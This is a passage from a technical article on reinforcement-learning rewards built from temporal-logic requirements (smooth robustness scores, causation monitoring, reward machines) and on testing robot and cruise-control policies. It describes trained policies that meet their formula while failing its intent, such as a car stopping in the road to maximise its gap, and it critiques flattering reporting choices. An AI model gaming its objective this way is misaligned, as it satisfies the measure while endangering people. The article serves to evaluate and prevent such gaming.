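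$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i m_i - \delta\,\operatorname{erf}(\mu\delta)\Big)$$

where δ is the difference between the largest and the smallest of the n values, μ is 0.3, and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. The score is an average with a penalty for uneven values. For the values 1, 1 and 3 it gives 1.26, and for 1, 1 and 1.5 it gives 1.14. The standard score is 1 in both cases, so it gives no credit for the improvement from 1.5 to 3.

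The sign of an SSS score doesn't reliably show whether a run satisfies the requirement. For the car that drops to 4 m once, the score is (104 − 16)/8 = +11, although the run violates Requirement 1. Singh and Saha argue that this doesn't matter in training, because a reward only has to rank behaviours. They also cite a proof by Várnai and Dimarogonas that no rule for "and" can at once be smooth, have a reliable sign, and return the common value when all its inputs are equal.

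The table gives the average distance covered in metres and, after the semicolon, the number of safe runs out of 100. HalfCheetah has no safety requirement.

| Robot | Standard | Arithmetic-geometric | Smooth minimum | SoftMax | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 308 | 406 | 112 | 471 | 542 |
| Hopper | 12.1; 99 | 12.7; 0 | 0.0; 0 | 14.0; 100 | 17.3; 100 |
| Ant | 35.0; 99 | 40.0; 100 | 0.3; 100 | 38.6; 100 | 85.0; 100 |
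| Walker | 8.6; 99 | −0.1; 0 | −0.1; 0 | −4.5; 94 | 18.7; 100 |
| Swimmer | −1.6; 100 | 0.8; 100 | 0.3; 100 | 0.1; 3 | 7.2; 99 |
| Humanoid | 6.7; 99 | 18.4; 100 | 2.3; 100 | 7.9; 100 | 26.8; 100 |

The SSS policies went furthest on every task and were almost always safe. The standard score produced equally safe but slower policies. Shadowing probably explains the slower speed. A robot's height can only be so far from its limits, so once height has the smallest margin, moving faster no longer raises the score.

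The size of SSS's lead is less certain than the table suggests. Singh and Saha chose its settings after trials on Hopper, but took the older scores' settings from earlier papers. The 100 test runs also show only how one trained policy varies, not how much the result would change with retraining. That change may be large, since the journal article reports 542 m for HalfCheetah in its main comparison but 416 m in a later test with the same score and training length. At 416 m, SSS would be behind SoftMax.

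The thresholds in the formula matter as much as the choice of score. In another Hopper experiment, raising the threshold for forward movement from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the distance travelled from 15.9 to 20.7 m, because the robot had to do more for the same reward. At thresholds of 1 and 2, training failed and all 100 runs were unsafe. Singh and Saha attribute this to the robot hopping too fast and falling. But these policies covered −0.02 m and earned about 3 points of the environment's own reward, compared with 3,579 at the threshold of 0.5, so they seem to have fallen almost at once. Another explanation is that a high threshold makes the early rewards negative. If a fall ends the run, as it does by default in this environment, the sign of the reward would then matter, because the robot could stop losing points by falling immediately.

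### Rewards from causation monitoring

Tang and colleagues replace the score with the causation distance, which measures how far the current reading is from contributing to a violation. In the cruise-control run with the 2 s deadline, the distance rises from −3 at 5 s to +1 at 6 s, so the policy gets credit for recovering, whereas the highest score still possible would stay at −3.

A goal such as "reach the chosen speed within 20 s" would stop affecting the reward after 20 s, so their method puts an "always" in front of it, which makes the goal apply again from every moment. The method also smooths the minima and maxima and, like Aksaray's, gives the network a stretch of recent states.

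On simulated control tasks, Tang and colleagues compared this reward with hand-written ones and with rewards based on the robustness score. They report that with it, training converged more stably and the policies did better on three measures. But the rewards are still added up over the run, so a large total doesn't rule out a violation.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small program that tracks how far the requirement has progressed during a run and issues the reward. For the cruise-control recovery rule, it could have three modes: the gap is long enough, the gap is too short and a timer is running, or the deadline has passed. The policy receives the mode and the timer along with the gap, so at 12 m its input shows whether three seconds remain or one.

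Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, build such machines automatically from STL formulas. Their program translates the formula into an automaton, a set of modes with rules for moving between them, in which each deadline can start its own timer. The memory is a list of these timers with the modes they belong to. The machine pays a reward r at each step spent in an acceptable mode and discounts later rewards by 1 − r, so a run that never leaves the acceptable modes earns

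$$r + r(1-r) + r(1-r)^2 + \dots = 1$$

Bozkurt and colleagues show that a policy with an expected total of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. In practice, trained policies usually fall a little below 1, and a tester can only estimate the expected total from runs.

The paper's method does not maximise the average score, because an average can hide frequent violations. It still encourages a safety margin by treating each reading as slightly uncertain. In one example, a position exactly on the boundary of a target region counts as half inside, and a position 0.1 further in counts as 60 per cent inside.

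The experiments use five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robot hand. In each, the formulas apply to one horizontal position, x, rescaled so that the same limits suit every task. The partial formula requires x to rise above 3, later fall below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. The full formula also requires x to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to either target.

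The comparison policies had to learn from past readings. Some received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x, and one used an LSTM. Their reward was the running STL score. All methods used the PPO algorithm for 400,000 steps, with five training runs each.

The policies with reward machines quickly satisfied the partial formula in every evaluation run. They beat the comparison policies on all tasks except Fetch, a robot-arm task, where the comparison policies were competitive. With the deadline added, the comparison policies did much worse, while those with reward machines still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs. A version without the uncertain boundaries satisfied the formula about as often, but usually with smaller margins.

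A run lasted at most 500 steps, so the policy with 500 past values had the complete history of x, and missing information can't explain why it still did poorly. Either the network could not extract the deadline from so many numbers or the STL score was a poor reward. The experiment can't show which, because the reward machine changes both the memory and the reward.

Two reporting choices also make the results look better. Bozkurt and colleagues counted negative scores as zero in the averages, which hides how badly the failed runs went. They also smoothed the learning curves with a filter that keeps the highest of several neighbouring values. Both choices apply to every method, so they affect the ranking less than the absolute scores.

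### What a high score means after training

Bozkurt and colleagues judged each policy on the formula it had learned from. This tests whether training worked, but it is weaker evidence of safety, because the policy may satisfy the formula in a way that the formula's writer would reject.

Suppose a car drives at 26 m/s, 30 m behind another that holds 20 m/s. One policy brakes at 2 m/s² until the first car matches the speed of the car ahead. Another brakes at 6 m/s² until the first car stops in the road.

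| Over 7 s, one reading per second | Follows | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Score on Requirement 1 (m) | +16 | +22 |
| Score on Requirement 2 (m) | +6 | +24 |
| Sum of the margins of "at least 5 m" | 142 | 421 |
| Distance driven (m) | 149 | 56 |

Stopping scores higher on both requirements, and higher still when the algorithm adds up the margins, because the gap keeps growing as the other car drives away. A driver following 30 m behind at the same speed, with equally good brakes, will hit the stopped car if they take more than about 1.2 s to react.

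More test drives wouldn't reveal the problem, because even 299 drives without a violation support only a claim about Requirement 1, which doesn't cover the behavior at issue here. When a policy never trained on Requirement 1, a large gap suggests careful driving in general, since the policy had no special incentive to produce it. Training on the requirement creates that incentive, so a large gap becomes much weaker evidence of careful driving.

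Singh and Saha measured what looks like a similar case. The Swimmer policy trained on the standard score was safe in all 100 runs, with an average score of 0.37, but it finished 1.6 m behind its starting point. The SSS policy had the same average score and swam 7.2 m forward. Singh and Saha describe the first policy as a controller that failed to make the robot move, and point out that the safety limits are easy to meet without much forward movement.

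The formula may have contributed to the policy's failure, because it requires a forward speed above 0.1 m/s only at some moment in each stretch of 15 steps, and a robot that rocks back and forth can satisfy that. An average score of 0.37 implies that the highest forward speed in each stretch averaged at least 0.47 m/s, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Similarly, the Walker policy trained on SoftMax had an average score of 0.33 and 94 safe runs, but it moved 4.5 m backwards. In both cases, the problem was visible in the distance covered, which was not part of the formula.

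### The case for training on the requirement

One could reply that every policy is optimised for something. If the designers care about the gap, it seems better to reward it directly than to reward a substitute and hope that safety follows. Hand-written rewards have the same weakness, often more severely. For example, two of Low and colleagues' Hopper policies earned nearly equal rewards but differed greatly in safety.

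Singh and Saha's data give this reply some support. On all six tasks, the SSS policies also got the highest environment reward, which their training never used. On HalfCheetah they got 10,454, compared with 5,755 for policies trained on the standard score. But that reward is mainly for moving forward, which the formulas also require, so it is not a very independent check. The comparison also doesn't include policies trained directly on the environment's reward.

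The reply is convincing as advice on training, but it doesn't settle how to test the trained policy. Even a good formula covers only some of the hazards, and training rewards a higher score even when that makes the omitted hazards more likely. A designer can follow the advice and still reserve some requirements for testing only.

### Precautions when testing

The most useful precaution is to evaluate the policy with formulas it never trains on, preferably written before training starts and by someone other than the reward's designer. These formulas should cover the same hazards using different quantities. For the cruise controller, one formula could require that the car never brake harder than 3.5 m/s² unless the gap is under 15 m. The policy that follows the car ahead passes by 1.5 m/s², and the policy that stops fails by 2.5 m/s². Other formulas could require a minimum distance to the car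 behind or a minimum speed when the road ahead is clear. Tightening the threshold on Requirement 1 would not help, because the stopped car would still pass.

A policy should be judged by the standard score of each complete run, whatever score it was trained on. An average over time can hide violations, even if it uses the standard score at each moment. The Hopper policy trained on the arithmetic-geometric mean had an average standard score of +0.58, yet all 100 of its runs broke the safety requirement. Singh and Saha found these violations because they also checked the lowest safety score in every run.

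The test also needs starting conditions and random seeds that were not used to train the policy or to choose between versions of it. If training used initial gaps of 20 to 40 m, the tester can draw new values from the intended range of use and report results for gaps outside the training range separately. Good results outside that range are evidence that the policy generalizes beyond the situations it was trained on.

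Finally, the report should include task performance alongside safety. For the cruise controller, this could be average speed, time taken to reach the driver's chosen speed, and number of unnecessary stops. These measures make it easy to spot a policy that scores +22 m but covers only 56 m in seven seconds on an open road.

If the policy fails an evaluation formula, its designers will want to add that formula to the reward and train again. This may well improve the policy, but a pass on the same formula no longer counts as independent evidence, so the tester has to write a new formula.
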